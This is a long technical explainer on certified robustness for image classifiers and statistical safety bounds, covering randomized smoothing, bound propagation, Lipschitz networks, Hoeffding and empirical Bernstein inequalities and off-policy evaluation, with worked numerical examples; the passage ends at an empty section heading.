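# How reliable certified robustness and safety bounds are under realistic operating conditions

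## What a robustness or safety certificate claims

A robustness or safety certificate is a mathematical proof that a learned system keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images. These networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person may see no difference, but the network assigns the wrong class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade in which researchers proposed one defence after another, showed that it worked against known attacks, and then saw stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it. Certificates are an attempt to escape this cycle, because a proof covers every change of a given size, including changes that no attacker has tried. But the proof holds only under its conditions, so its value for a system in use depends on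 them.

### The parts of a claim

A typical claim is that an image classifier has a certified accuracy of about 60% at a radius of 2/255. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports one such classifier in its benchmark of certified training, which trains a network to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss. The classifier was trained with a method called TAPS on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classifies 74.44% of the test images correctly. For 61.27% of the test images, a program also proved that no change within that radius makes the answer wrong.

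The property in this claim is that the network's answer stays equal to the correct label. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a single prediction shows only that the prediction is stable, so if the network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only certified images that the network also classifies correctly. This is possible on a test set, where people have supplied the labels, but not for an image that arrives during operation.

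The perturbation set contains every permitted altered version of the input. Here, that means every image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 2/255 of the full range, or two brightness steps. This set is a ball of radius 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. Other certificates use the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the change. Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a change with an ℓ∞ size of 2/255 but an ℓ2 length of about 0.43, so a radius means very little without its norm. A rotated photograph, or one with a sticker over part of the object, nearly always lies outside both kinds of ball, so the certificate does not cover it.

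With the norm fixed, the definition of local robustness is short. A classifier f is ε-robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Programs that look for a proof usually work with the scores the network gives each class. Let F_c(x) be the score for class c on input x, and let y be the correct class. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, state the task as finding, for each wrong class c, the smallest value of F_y(x′) − F_c(x′) over all permitted inputs x′. If this worst-case margin is positive for every wrong class, the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the ball.

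Each proof is local, meaning that it covers the neighbourhood of one image. The figure of 61.27% therefore represents 6,127 separate proofs, one for each certified image in the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set. Allowing for sampling error, the share for new images from the same source is within about one percentage point of that figure, at 95% confidence. The figure gives no guarantee for images from a different source.

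The network in the proof also differs from the one that runs, because the proof usually treats the network as a function on the real numbers, while a computer rounds. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a program for proving properties of networks and showed that its rules are correct in exact arithmetic. The program itself used floating-point numbers, because exact computation is usually at least ten times slower. They added checks on the accumulated rounding error but say that these do not guarantee a correct result.

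### Kinds of guarantee

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a set. It is sound if every proof it claims is true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component that passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. All known methods for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, so a verifier that is both sound and complete can be very slow on these networks.

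Most verifiers that handle larger networks are therefore incomplete. They compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin, and if the bound is positive, so is the margin. If the bound is negative, either the network is vulnerable or the bound is too loose, and the verifier cannot determine which. Better engineering can help only up to a theoretical limit. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius within a constant factor of the radius a complete verifier could certify.

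The TAPS claim is deterministic, so the proofs hold without exception if the verifier is sound. Other certificates are probabilistic. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, but estimates the vote from a random sample, which can be misleading. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) allowed a failure probability α of 0.001 per certificate. This probability comes from the random noise that the certifying program draws and doesn't depend on how likely an attack is. It applies to each input separately, so a run over 10,000 images may produce up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues don't correct for this, and it hardly affects the reported accuracy, but it may matter more to someone who relies on one particular certificate.

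Statements about sampling-based certificates can be asymptotic or finite-sample. An asymptotic statement describes what happens as the number of samples grows without limit, while a finite-sample bound holds at the number actually drawn. For example, if a classifier gives the same answer to every input, no perturbation can change its answer, and the radius that smoothing certifies for it tends to infinity as the number of samples grows. But the radius grows very slowly. Cohen and colleagues calculate that even for this classifier, certifying a radius of four times the standard deviation of the noise takes roughly 100,000 samples.

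### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

The quantity that everyone would like to know is true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every permitted change. For a network of useful size nobody can usually compute it. Two measurable numbers enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried. The inequality holds only if all three numbers refer to the same network, test inputs and perturbation set. The left half also requires a sound verifier, and holds only with the stated confidence when the certificate is probabilistic.

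The bracket is narrow for the TAPS network. Mao and colleagues measured an attacked accuracy of 62.62%, so true robust accuracy lies between 61.27% and 62.62%, with only about 135 images undecided. They also trained a network by adversarial training, which uses perturbed images found by an attack and involves no proof. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss. This network classifies 88.67% of unperturbed images correctly and has an attacked accuracy of 72.41%. The benchmark lists its certified accuracy as approximately zero, so its bracket runs from about 0% to 72.41%.

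That zero means that the verifier certified none of the first ten test images within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. If those images are typical, the true success rate could plausibly be up to about a quarter. More importantly, failure to certify an image within the time limit does not show whether the network is vulnerable on that image.

Low certified accuracy can thus be due to the verifier rather than the network. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) tested a network that reads handwritten digits. A tight but compute-intensive verifier certified 22% of the inputs, partly because it often failed to converge. When they first ran a verifier that needed less compute, then used the tight one on the inputs still uncertified, the figure rose to 36% with the same network weights. The upper bound on true robust accuracy was 48%.

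An attack can prove that a network is vulnerable but, unlike a certificate, cannot prove that it is robust. A successful attack yields an input that anyone can feed to the network and check. A failed attack shows only that one search found no such input, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that inferring robustness from it confuses the failure of a heuristic search with a statement about all inputs. For a fixed network, better attacks can only lower the measured accuracy under attack, while better sound verifiers can only raise certified accuracy.

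### Three families of certificates

Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron, layer by layer, up to the final scores. The simplest version uses intervals. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, and a ReLU applied to the sum gives a value between 0 and 2. Intervals are sound and quick to compute but become looser with depth, so many verifiers use linear bounds instead, and some divide the problem into cases to make the method complete. These methods give deterministic certificates, mostly in the ℓ∞ norm, and work far better on networks trained for certification. The TAPS result is an example of this kind of certificate.

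A different approach bounds the sensitivity of the whole network at once. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of size r in the input never changes the output by more than L·r. In the ℓ2 norm the gap between two scores can then change by at most √2·L·r, so the answer cannot change within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1, a gap of 0.2 certifies a radius of about 0.14, or 36/255. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the whole network, but for an ordinary network the product is usually too large to certify a useful radius. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1. Computing the certificate then takes a single pass through the network, and the main limitation is the size of the radius. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal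 Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, report a CIFAR-10 network with 81.6% accuracy on unperturbed images. Its certified accuracy is 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. Because certified accuracy for the same network changes with the radius, the figure is incomplete unless the radius and its norm are also given.

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, has the network classify each copy, and derives a certified ℓ2 radius from the share of votes for the winning class. It needs no access to the network's internals, so researchers applied it to large networks early. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 images from ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, at a radius of 0.5, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025)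 reports 74% at the same radius. The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network, and strictly only to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A working system takes a finite vote and abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force it to abstain often while staying just inside the certified radius, even though the certificate rules out a changed answer there.

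### A safety property without image noise

Certificates can also cover properties that involve no reference image. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 small networks developed as a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the one with the lowest score is selected.

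One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both aircraft travelling faster than roughly 960 feet per second. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours in total. It timed out on another property, that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. It found a counterexample to a third property, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

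The claim covers a continuous region of flight conditions rather than a percentage of a test set, which makes it stronger than a count of robust images. It still concerns only one output of one network and assumes the sensor readings are correct. It does not establish that an aircraft following the advice would avoid the collision, a question Katz and colleagues left to future work.

### The operating point

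The value of these certificates depends on their operating point, meaning the sample size, confidence, radius, input dimension, computing time, arithmetic and length of operation at which someone uses the bound. The operating points in published results may be far from those of a working system. The ImageNet certificates of Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time. With 100 copies, the same system could make a prediction in 0.15 seconds, but without a radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports its main results at 10,000 copies. A machine that must respond several times a second may have time for far fewer, and the radius has to be recalculated for that smaller number.

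Anyone relying on a certificate therefore has to check whether the bound is still informative at the real system's operating point. A lower bound of zero on accuracy is true of every classifier, and so is an upper bound of one on failure probability. Someone choosing between methods also has to check whether the bounds rank them in the same order as their real behaviour would. For the two CIFAR-10 networks of Mao and colleagues, the rankings conflict. The TAPS network has a certified accuracy of 61%, against roughly zero for the adversarially trained network, but the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is almost ten points higher. The published bounds do not settle whether its true robust accuracy is higher or lower than the TAPS network's.

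## Finding which term of a bound dominates

Many bounds are sums, and usually one term determines whether the bound is informative at a given operating point. That term may not be the one the paper emphasises. The leading term determines the size of the bound in the limit, for instance as the sample grows. The tail terms vanish in that limit, or the proof assumes they are small, but at the sample size of a real system one of them may be the largest.

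Finding the dominant term requires writing out the bound with all its constants, because notation such as O(1/√n) gives only the rate at which a bound shrinks. Computing the leading term and each tail term separately, using the values of the operating point, then shows which is largest. Setting two terms, or two competing bounds, equal to each other and solving for the sample size, radius or network depth gives the value at which their order changes.

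### A worked example

Suppose an engineer tests a controller on n independent runs and gives each run a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is a failure. The engineer knows the average loss in the sample and wants an upper bound on the true average. By Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, with probability at least 1 − δ the true average exceeds the sample average by at most

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This width is the same however much the losses vary, so it has to allow for the most variable losses possible. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that also uses the sample variance V. Its width is

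√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Such results are called empirical Bernstein bounds. The first term is the leading term, and the second is a tail term that shrinks like 1/n.

Let V be 0.01 and δ be 0.001. A sample of 100 runs with one failure and 99 losses of zero has exactly this variance. The logarithms are ln(1/δ) = 6.908 and ln(2/δ) = 7.601. At n = 100, Hoeffding's width is √(6.908/200) = 0.186. The empirical Bernstein bound has a leading term of √(0.02 × 7.601/100) = 0.039 and a tail term of 7 × 7.601/297 = 0.179, which add up to 0.218. The bound that uses more information is therefore the wider one. With V held at 0.01, larger samples reverse the order:

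| n | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein, leading term | Empirical Bernstein, tail term | Empirical Bernstein, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1858 | 0.0390 | 0.1791 | 0.2181 |
| 148 | 0.1528 | 0.0320 | 0.1206 | 0.1527 |
| 1,000 | 0.0588 | 0.0123 | 0.0178 | 0.0301 |
| 2,071 | 0.0408 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 | 0.0171 |
| 10,000 | 0.0186 | 0.0039 | 0.0018 | 0.0057 |

The empirical Bernstein bound becomes narrower than Hoeffding's at n = 148. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) mentions a refinement by Gao and Zhou that replaces n − 1 with n in the tail term, which moves the crossover to 146. The tail term stays larger than the leading term until n is about 49 ln(2/δ)/(18V), or roughly 2,070. Between n = 148 and n ≈ 2,070, the empirical Bernstein bound is narrower than Hoeffding's even though most of its width comes from the tail term.

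The tail term is so large mainly because the variance has to be estimated. In their proof, Maurer and Pontil start from Bennett's inequality, which requires the true variance and has a tail term of only ln(1/δ)/(3n). They then replace the true variance with an upper estimate from the sample, and split the failure probability δ between this estimate and the average. The estimate contributes six-sevenths of the final tail term. With a known variance of 0.01, Bennett's bound would have a total width of 0.060 at n = 100. Estimating the variance makes the bound more than three times as wide at that sample size, though the textbook's description of the overall effect as relatively small is fair for large samples.

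The dominant term determines what would improve the bound. At n = 100, doubling the number of runs nearly halves the empirical Bernstein width, whereas a less variable controller would hardly change it. With 93 runs or fewer, the empirical Bernstein bound is wider than Hoeffding's at this confidence level even if every run has the same loss. Once the variance term dominates, halving the width takes four times as many runs, and reducing the variance becomes worthwhile.

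The constants depend on the claim. The bounds above are one-sided. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) uses the two-sided version, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(4/α), where α is the total failure probability. If the engineer also uses the test runs to choose one controller from an infinite family, the bound has to hold for every candidate at once. Maurer and Pontil prove such a bound for some families, but the coefficient of the tail term rises from 7/3 to 15, and the logarithm grows with the richness of the family. At δ = 0.001, even for the simplest possible family, this tail term exceeds 1 for samples of up to 139 runs, which makes the bound uninformative because a loss cannot exceed 1.

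An engineer who compares only two bounds can also miss a tighter third one. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) notes that empirical Bernstein bounds tend to be loose on small samples because they give up tightness for a simple formula. When every loss is either 0 or 1, the engineer can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution. For one failure in 100 runs, it gives an upper bound of 8.9% on the failure rate, compared with 19.6% from Hoeffding's inequality and 22.8% from the empirical Bernstein bound at the same confidence.

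### A range far larger than the data

In the example, the losses lie between 0 and 1. If they lie between 0 and some larger number b, Hoeffding's width and the Bernstein tail term are both multiplied by b. This can make both bounds too wide to be useful, as it does in off-policy evaluation.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Off-policy evaluation uses records of an older policy to estimate how well a new one would perform, without having to run the new one untested. The usual method weights each recorded result by the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would. For a sequence of actions, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the ratio can reach almost 3 at each of 20 steps, the weight can exceed a billion.

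Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied such a case with a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. They recorded 100,000 runs of 20 steps and scaled the results so that the true performance of any policy lies between 0 and 1. The average weighted result was 0.191 and the largest about 316. They then computed a lower bound on the new policy's performance at 95% confidence, using four inequalities on the same data:

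| Inequality | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are correct but useless, since performance cannot be below zero. Both imply a largest possible weighted result of about 1.5 billion. The paper gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion, but the difference does not change the conclusion. The tail term accounts for almost all of the −129,703, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 130 billion runs. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest result observed rather than the largest possible, but it applies only if all the runs come from one old policy.

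The last row shows the new inequality of Thomas and colleagues. They replace every weighted result above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one. In this example the best threshold is around 100, which reduces the tail term to about 0.009. A much lower threshold would reduce the average too much, and a much higher one would make the tail term large again. The threshold must not depend on the data used in the bound, so they choose it using one-twentieth of the runs and compute the bound from the rest, a procedure they call ad hoc.

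Another test of the method used an advertising simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. With two million simulated visitors, the truncated bound was 0.077 clicks per visitor, just above the old policy's 0.0765 and enough to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The new policy's actual rate was about 0.086. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

Truncation is safe only for a lower bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a safety certificate rather than a symmetric standard error, and notes that rewards which can be negative must be shifted and rescaled first. For an upper bound on a risk, cutting off large values understates the risk. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) uses an empirical Bernstein bound as an upper bound on risk when few patients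 are available. The method assumes a fixed limit on the patients' weights, but the paper suggests estimating the limit from the largest weight in the sample after capping extreme values. The theorem requires a limit that holds with certainty, so a bound with an estimated limit is not guaranteed. In the mountain car data, using the observed maximum of 316 as the limit would shrink the tail term from about 130,000 to 0.03, but the possible maximum is over a billion.

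Later methods reduce the influence of large weights more gradually. In *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024) compress these weights logarithmically instead of cutting them off at a threshold. They prove that their bound on a policy's worst-case performance is tighter than those of the competing methods they consider.

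### A failure probability larger than the risk

A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ has a chance of up to δ of being wrong because the sample was misleading. If the bound on the failure rate is u, the chance of failure on any single run, allowing for a misleading sample, is at most u + δ. When the aim is to show that failures are very rare, δ can easily be the larger term.

Suppose the controller completes a million test runs without a failure. The sample variance is then zero, so only the tail term of the empirical Bernstein bound remains. At δ = 0.001, this term is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Adding δ gives 1.02 × 10⁻³, more than fifty times the tail term alone. More test runs cannot bring this sum below 0.001 unless δ is reduced.

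Choosing a smaller δ before the test solves most of the problem, because u depends on δ only through a logarithm. For this sample size, the sum is smallest when δ is 7/(3(n − 1)), or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The tail term then rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the sum falls to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, a thirtieth of its earlier value for the same million runs. However, lowering δ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ makes Hoeffding's width 1.7 times as large and the Bernstein tail term 2.8 times as large. In the example with a variance of 0.01, this moves the crossover between the two bounds from 148 runs to about 382.

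The same problem can affect certificates from randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.001 chance that a certificate is false, which is too high for anyone who needs that chance to be one in a million, especially as the failure probabilities add up over time. With a fixed number of noisy copies of the input, a smaller failure probability also lowers the largest radius that smoothing can certify.

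### Constants multiplied across layers

The huge range in the mountain car example comes from assuming the worst ratio at all 20 steps. Bounds on deep networks can grow the same way if they use the worst layer's constant for every layer.

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan et al., 2026) analyses such a bound for SecureCrown, a program that lets the owner of a network and the owner of an input verify robustness together without showing each other their data. The program carries linear bounds backwards through the network, multiplying a matrix of coefficients by the weights of each layer in turn. It uses numbers with 26 binary digits after the point, so each rounding changes a value by up to 2⁻²⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Later multiplications can amplify these errors, which could push a negative bound on the margin above zero and make a failed proof appear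 to succeed.

For m layers, the simpler bound on the accumulated error in the coefficients is

(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(m−1)) · Δ.

Here Δ is the largest rounding error that a single step adds to a row of the matrix. The size of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one of its neurons, and ρ is an upper limit on this size for all the layers. If ρ is greater than 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth. Song and colleagues also derive a sharper bound that keeps the layers separate:

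Δ₁ + κ₁Δ₂ + κ₁κ₂Δ₃ + … + κ₁κ₂⋯κ_(m−1)Δ_m.

Each κ is the size of one layer after the verifier multiplies the layer's weights by the slopes of its linear approximation of the preceding ReLUs. These slopes are between 0 and 1, so κ is never greater than the layer's original size and may be much smaller.

A hypothetical seven-layer network shows how much this can matter. Its fourth layer has a factor of 10, each other layer has a factor of 0.8, and every step adds the same error Δ. The simpler bound is 1,111,111 Δ, while the layer-wise bound is about 15.4 Δ. If each step produces a matrix with 256 columns, Δ is at most 256 × 2⁻²⁶, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. For the same network and arithmetic, the first bound then allows an error of about 4.2, large enough to make most certificates worthless, and the second allows 0.00006.

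Song and colleagues describe the exponential case as a conservative worst case rather than typical behaviour, and argue that modern training usually prevents weights from growing out of control. This argument is less convincing than the algebra, because the size of a layer is a sum over all the weights feeding a neuron. If 256 weights average 0.05 in absolute value, the size is 12.8. The layer-wise bound can therefore also grow exponentially unless the slopes greatly reduce that size.

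Their measurements give better support. On eight networks, with up to 100 images per setting, SecureCrown reached the same verdict as an ordinary verifier every time. The average relative error in the margin ranged from less than one millionth for the smallest network to about 9% for a seven-layer network at a large radius, where neither program could certify any image. The errors grew with depth. These results do not rule out a wrong verdict on another network or on an image whose margin is closer to zero.

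The measurements also suggest that more of the error comes from a small constant, normally 10⁻⁴, that SecureCrown adds to a denominator to avoid division by zero than from rounding. When Song and colleagues repeatedly multiplied this constant by ten on one network, starting from the normal setting, the relative error rose almost tenfold each time. If rounding had dominated, the error would hardly have changed. The constant also slightly alters the linear approximation on which the proof depends. Song and colleagues leave for future work a correction that would restore provable soundness.

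### What an asymptotic rate can rank

When the variance is positive, Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound both shrink like 1/√n, so a finer comparison uses the constant in front of that rate. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, rank confidence intervals by the limit of √n times their width. At 95% confidence, Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein interval ranks ahead of Hoeffding's whenever the standard deviation is below 0.458. But with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a sample of 50, Maurer and Pontil's interval is wider, extending 0.25 to either side of the average compared with 0.19 for Hoeffding's. The order reverses because of the tail term, which the limit does not include.

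Experiments show the same reversal. In the tests of *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021), Maurer and Pontil's bound was the least tight for small samples and the tightest for several thousand observations or more. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) likewise favors empirical Bernstein bounds only for low-variance data and large samples. Some comparisons give no sample size. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) reports a better bound for choosing among policies, but only for "n sufficiently large". A reader with 500 records would have to find the constants to work out whether 500 is large enough.

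Asymptotic results are still useful for planning, because they show how much more data a narrower bound will eventually require and where a method can improve. Maurer and Pontil's interval has a slightly larger limiting width than one based on the true variance, because part of its failure probability goes to estimating the variance. Later methods removed this gap. Shekhar and Ramdas then proved a minimum width for any valid interval at a given finite sample size, and showed that intervals based on betting match it up to a factor of two and a logarithmic term.

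The betting method tests each possible value of the true average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler's money reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. An analyst can therefore exclude any value against which the gambler reaches that target. Hoeffding's inequality corresponds to bets of a fixed size. Voráček and Orabona instead adjust each bet to the number of rounds left and the money still needed, and stop once the gambler reaches the target. They prove that this version excludes every value that the fixed bets exclude, so its interval is no wider than Hoeffding's at any sample size. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) similarly proves that, for yes-or-no data, an interval based on relative entropy, a measure of the difference between two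 distributions, always lies inside one of the empirical Bernstein type. With results like these, an analyst can rank two methods at every operating point the results cover without calculating a crossover.

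## Recomputing a sampling-based certificate for the available queries

For randomized smoothing, a short formula is enough to recalculate a certificate at a new operating point. The sampling budget N is the number of noisy copies of an input that the network classifies to estimate the vote share for one certificate. Research papers often use N = 100,000, while a running service may be able to run only 100. A smaller N makes the estimate less precise. It also lowers the maximum radius that can be certified for any input, however robust the network is.

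### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The certificate concerns the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but the certification program works with a finite number:

1. It classifies a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and takes the most frequent class as its candidate.
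2. It classifies N fresh noisy copies and counts the votes k for the candidate.
3. It computes a lower bound p on the candidate's true vote share with the Clopper–Pearson method. This is the share at which k or more votes out of N would occur with probability α.
4. If p is above 1/2, it returns the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the candidate wins 95,000 of 100,000 votes and α is 0.001, then p is about 0.948 and the ℓ2 radius is 1.62σ, or 0.81 when σ = 0.5.

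Step 2 needs fresh copies because a class chosen for its high vote count in one batch probably got more votes in that batch than it would on average. Step 3 needs an exact interval. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate intervals can overestimate the radius for small samples or extreme vote shares. For example, the textbook normal approximation gives a standard error of zero when all 100 votes agree, and so would certify an infinite radius.

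### Why the radius holds

An attacker who adds a change δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof asks how many votes the candidate could lose as a result, given only that its share was at least p before the shift. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on distinguishing two distributions, identifies the worst case. It is a classifier that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and assigns the candidate class on the side away from the attack. After the shift, the candidate's share under this classifier is

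Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). No other classifier with the same initial share can lose more votes, so the radius holds for every network.

The bound is also tight, meaning that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any change longer than R, the flat-boundary classifier matches the observed vote share but gives a different answer after the change. A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier that returns one class in an interval around the input and another class everywhere else. Its smoothed answer is the same at every point, yet its certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

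### The ceiling set by the sampling budget

The largest possible radius occurs when all N votes agree. If the true share is p, this happens with probability p^N. Setting p^N equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/N), so the radius cannot exceed

σΦ⁻¹( α^(1/N) ).

At α = 0.001, a program that draws fewer than ten copies must abstain, because even a unanimous vote leaves the lower bound below 1/2. The table gives the radius for larger budgets when all votes agree and when 95% agree.

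| N | All votes agree | 95% of votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.01σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.44σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.58σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.62σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.64σ |

For an image with a 95% vote share, 10,000 copies already give nearly the full radius, and only a network that performs better under noise would increase it much. If the network almost never errs on an image, the number of copies limits the radius, which grows very slowly as copies are added. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, roughly twice the approximate figure that Cohen and colleagues give, and a radius of 5σ takes about 24 million.

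The ceiling explains a sudden drop in the results of Cohen and colleagues. With σ = 0.5, their ImageNet classifier has a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2.0, because the largest radius it can certify at this budget is 3.81 × 0.5, or about 1.91. The paper's summary table mistakenly attributes a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. The detailed results show that this figure belongs to σ = 1.

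*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives an approximate formula for how the expected radius shrinks with fewer samples. The formula can help in choosing how many samples to use, but it relies on a normal approximation to the vote count, so it cannot replace the exact bound in a certificate.

### What a running service can afford

An ImageNet certificate that takes 110 seconds uses 100,000 network evaluations of about 1.1 milliseconds each. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. A service that receives a million images a day would need about 1,300 such processors running continuously. One processor could classify the same images, with one evaluation each, in less than 20 minutes. A single certificate with a radius of 5σ would take more than seven hours. Small devices are at a further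 disadvantage because they lack the parallel hardware to run the repeated evaluations simultaneously, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes.

The best-known result of Cohen and colleagues is a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25. That radius is 2σ, and certifying it takes at least 301 unanimous votes. If the service can collect only 100 votes per image, the largest radius it can certify is 0.375, so the same network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on the same images is zero.

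Raising the noise to σ = 0.5 lifts the ceiling on the certified radius to 0.75, so the service can certify a radius of 0.5 again, but accuracy on unperturbed images falls from 67% to 57%. The candidate class also needs a larger share of the votes to certify a radius of 0.5, at least 95 of 100 at N = 100 compared with about 84.5% at N = 100,000. The published certified accuracy of 46% for this noise level therefore does not carry over to N = 100, and the operator has to recount the votes with that budget to find the new figure.

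A service can also answer without certifying each image, and abstain when the vote is too close. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of ImageNet test images at 100 copies, 4% at 1,000 and 1% at 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that the ideal vote would have misclassified, so the share of correct answers fell only from 69% to 65%. The operator can use certificates computed offline to estimate what share of similar images is robust, but has no certified radius for a new image.

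An incoming image may already contain an attack when the service certifies it. The certificate is still useful. If the attacker's change was no larger than the certified radius r, the ball of radius r around the altered image contains the original, so both images get the same answer.

### The error rate over many inputs

Because α applies to each certificate separately, a million certificates at α = 0.001 could include about a thousand false ones on average, and the output doesn't identify which ones are false. The actual number may be much smaller, because a lower bound that is slightly too high leads to a false certificate only if the network is also vulnerable within the stated radius. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, also points out that the Clopper–Pearson bound can never be too high when the true vote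 share exceeds α^(1/N), which is 93.3% at N = 100 and α = 0.001.

For the accuracy of a classifier on a test set, Cohen and colleagues derive a correction. If the program certifies a share q of m test images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

( q − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ) / (1 − α).

For the 49% measured on 500 ImageNet images, with α and ρ both 0.001, this gives 48.0%. An operator who relies on every certificate being true, not just on the overall accuracy, needs a smaller α. With α set to 10⁻⁹, the probability that a million certificates are all true is at least 99.9%.

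This stricter setting lowers the ceiling on the certified radius more when N is smaller. At N = 100,000 the ceiling falls from 3.81σ to 3.53σ, which many operators could accept. At N = 1,000 it falls from 2.46σ to 2.04σ, and at N = 100 from 1.50σ to 0.89σ. With few queries, an operator may therefore have to choose between a useful radius and a low error rate.

### From a Euclidean radius to a change per pixel

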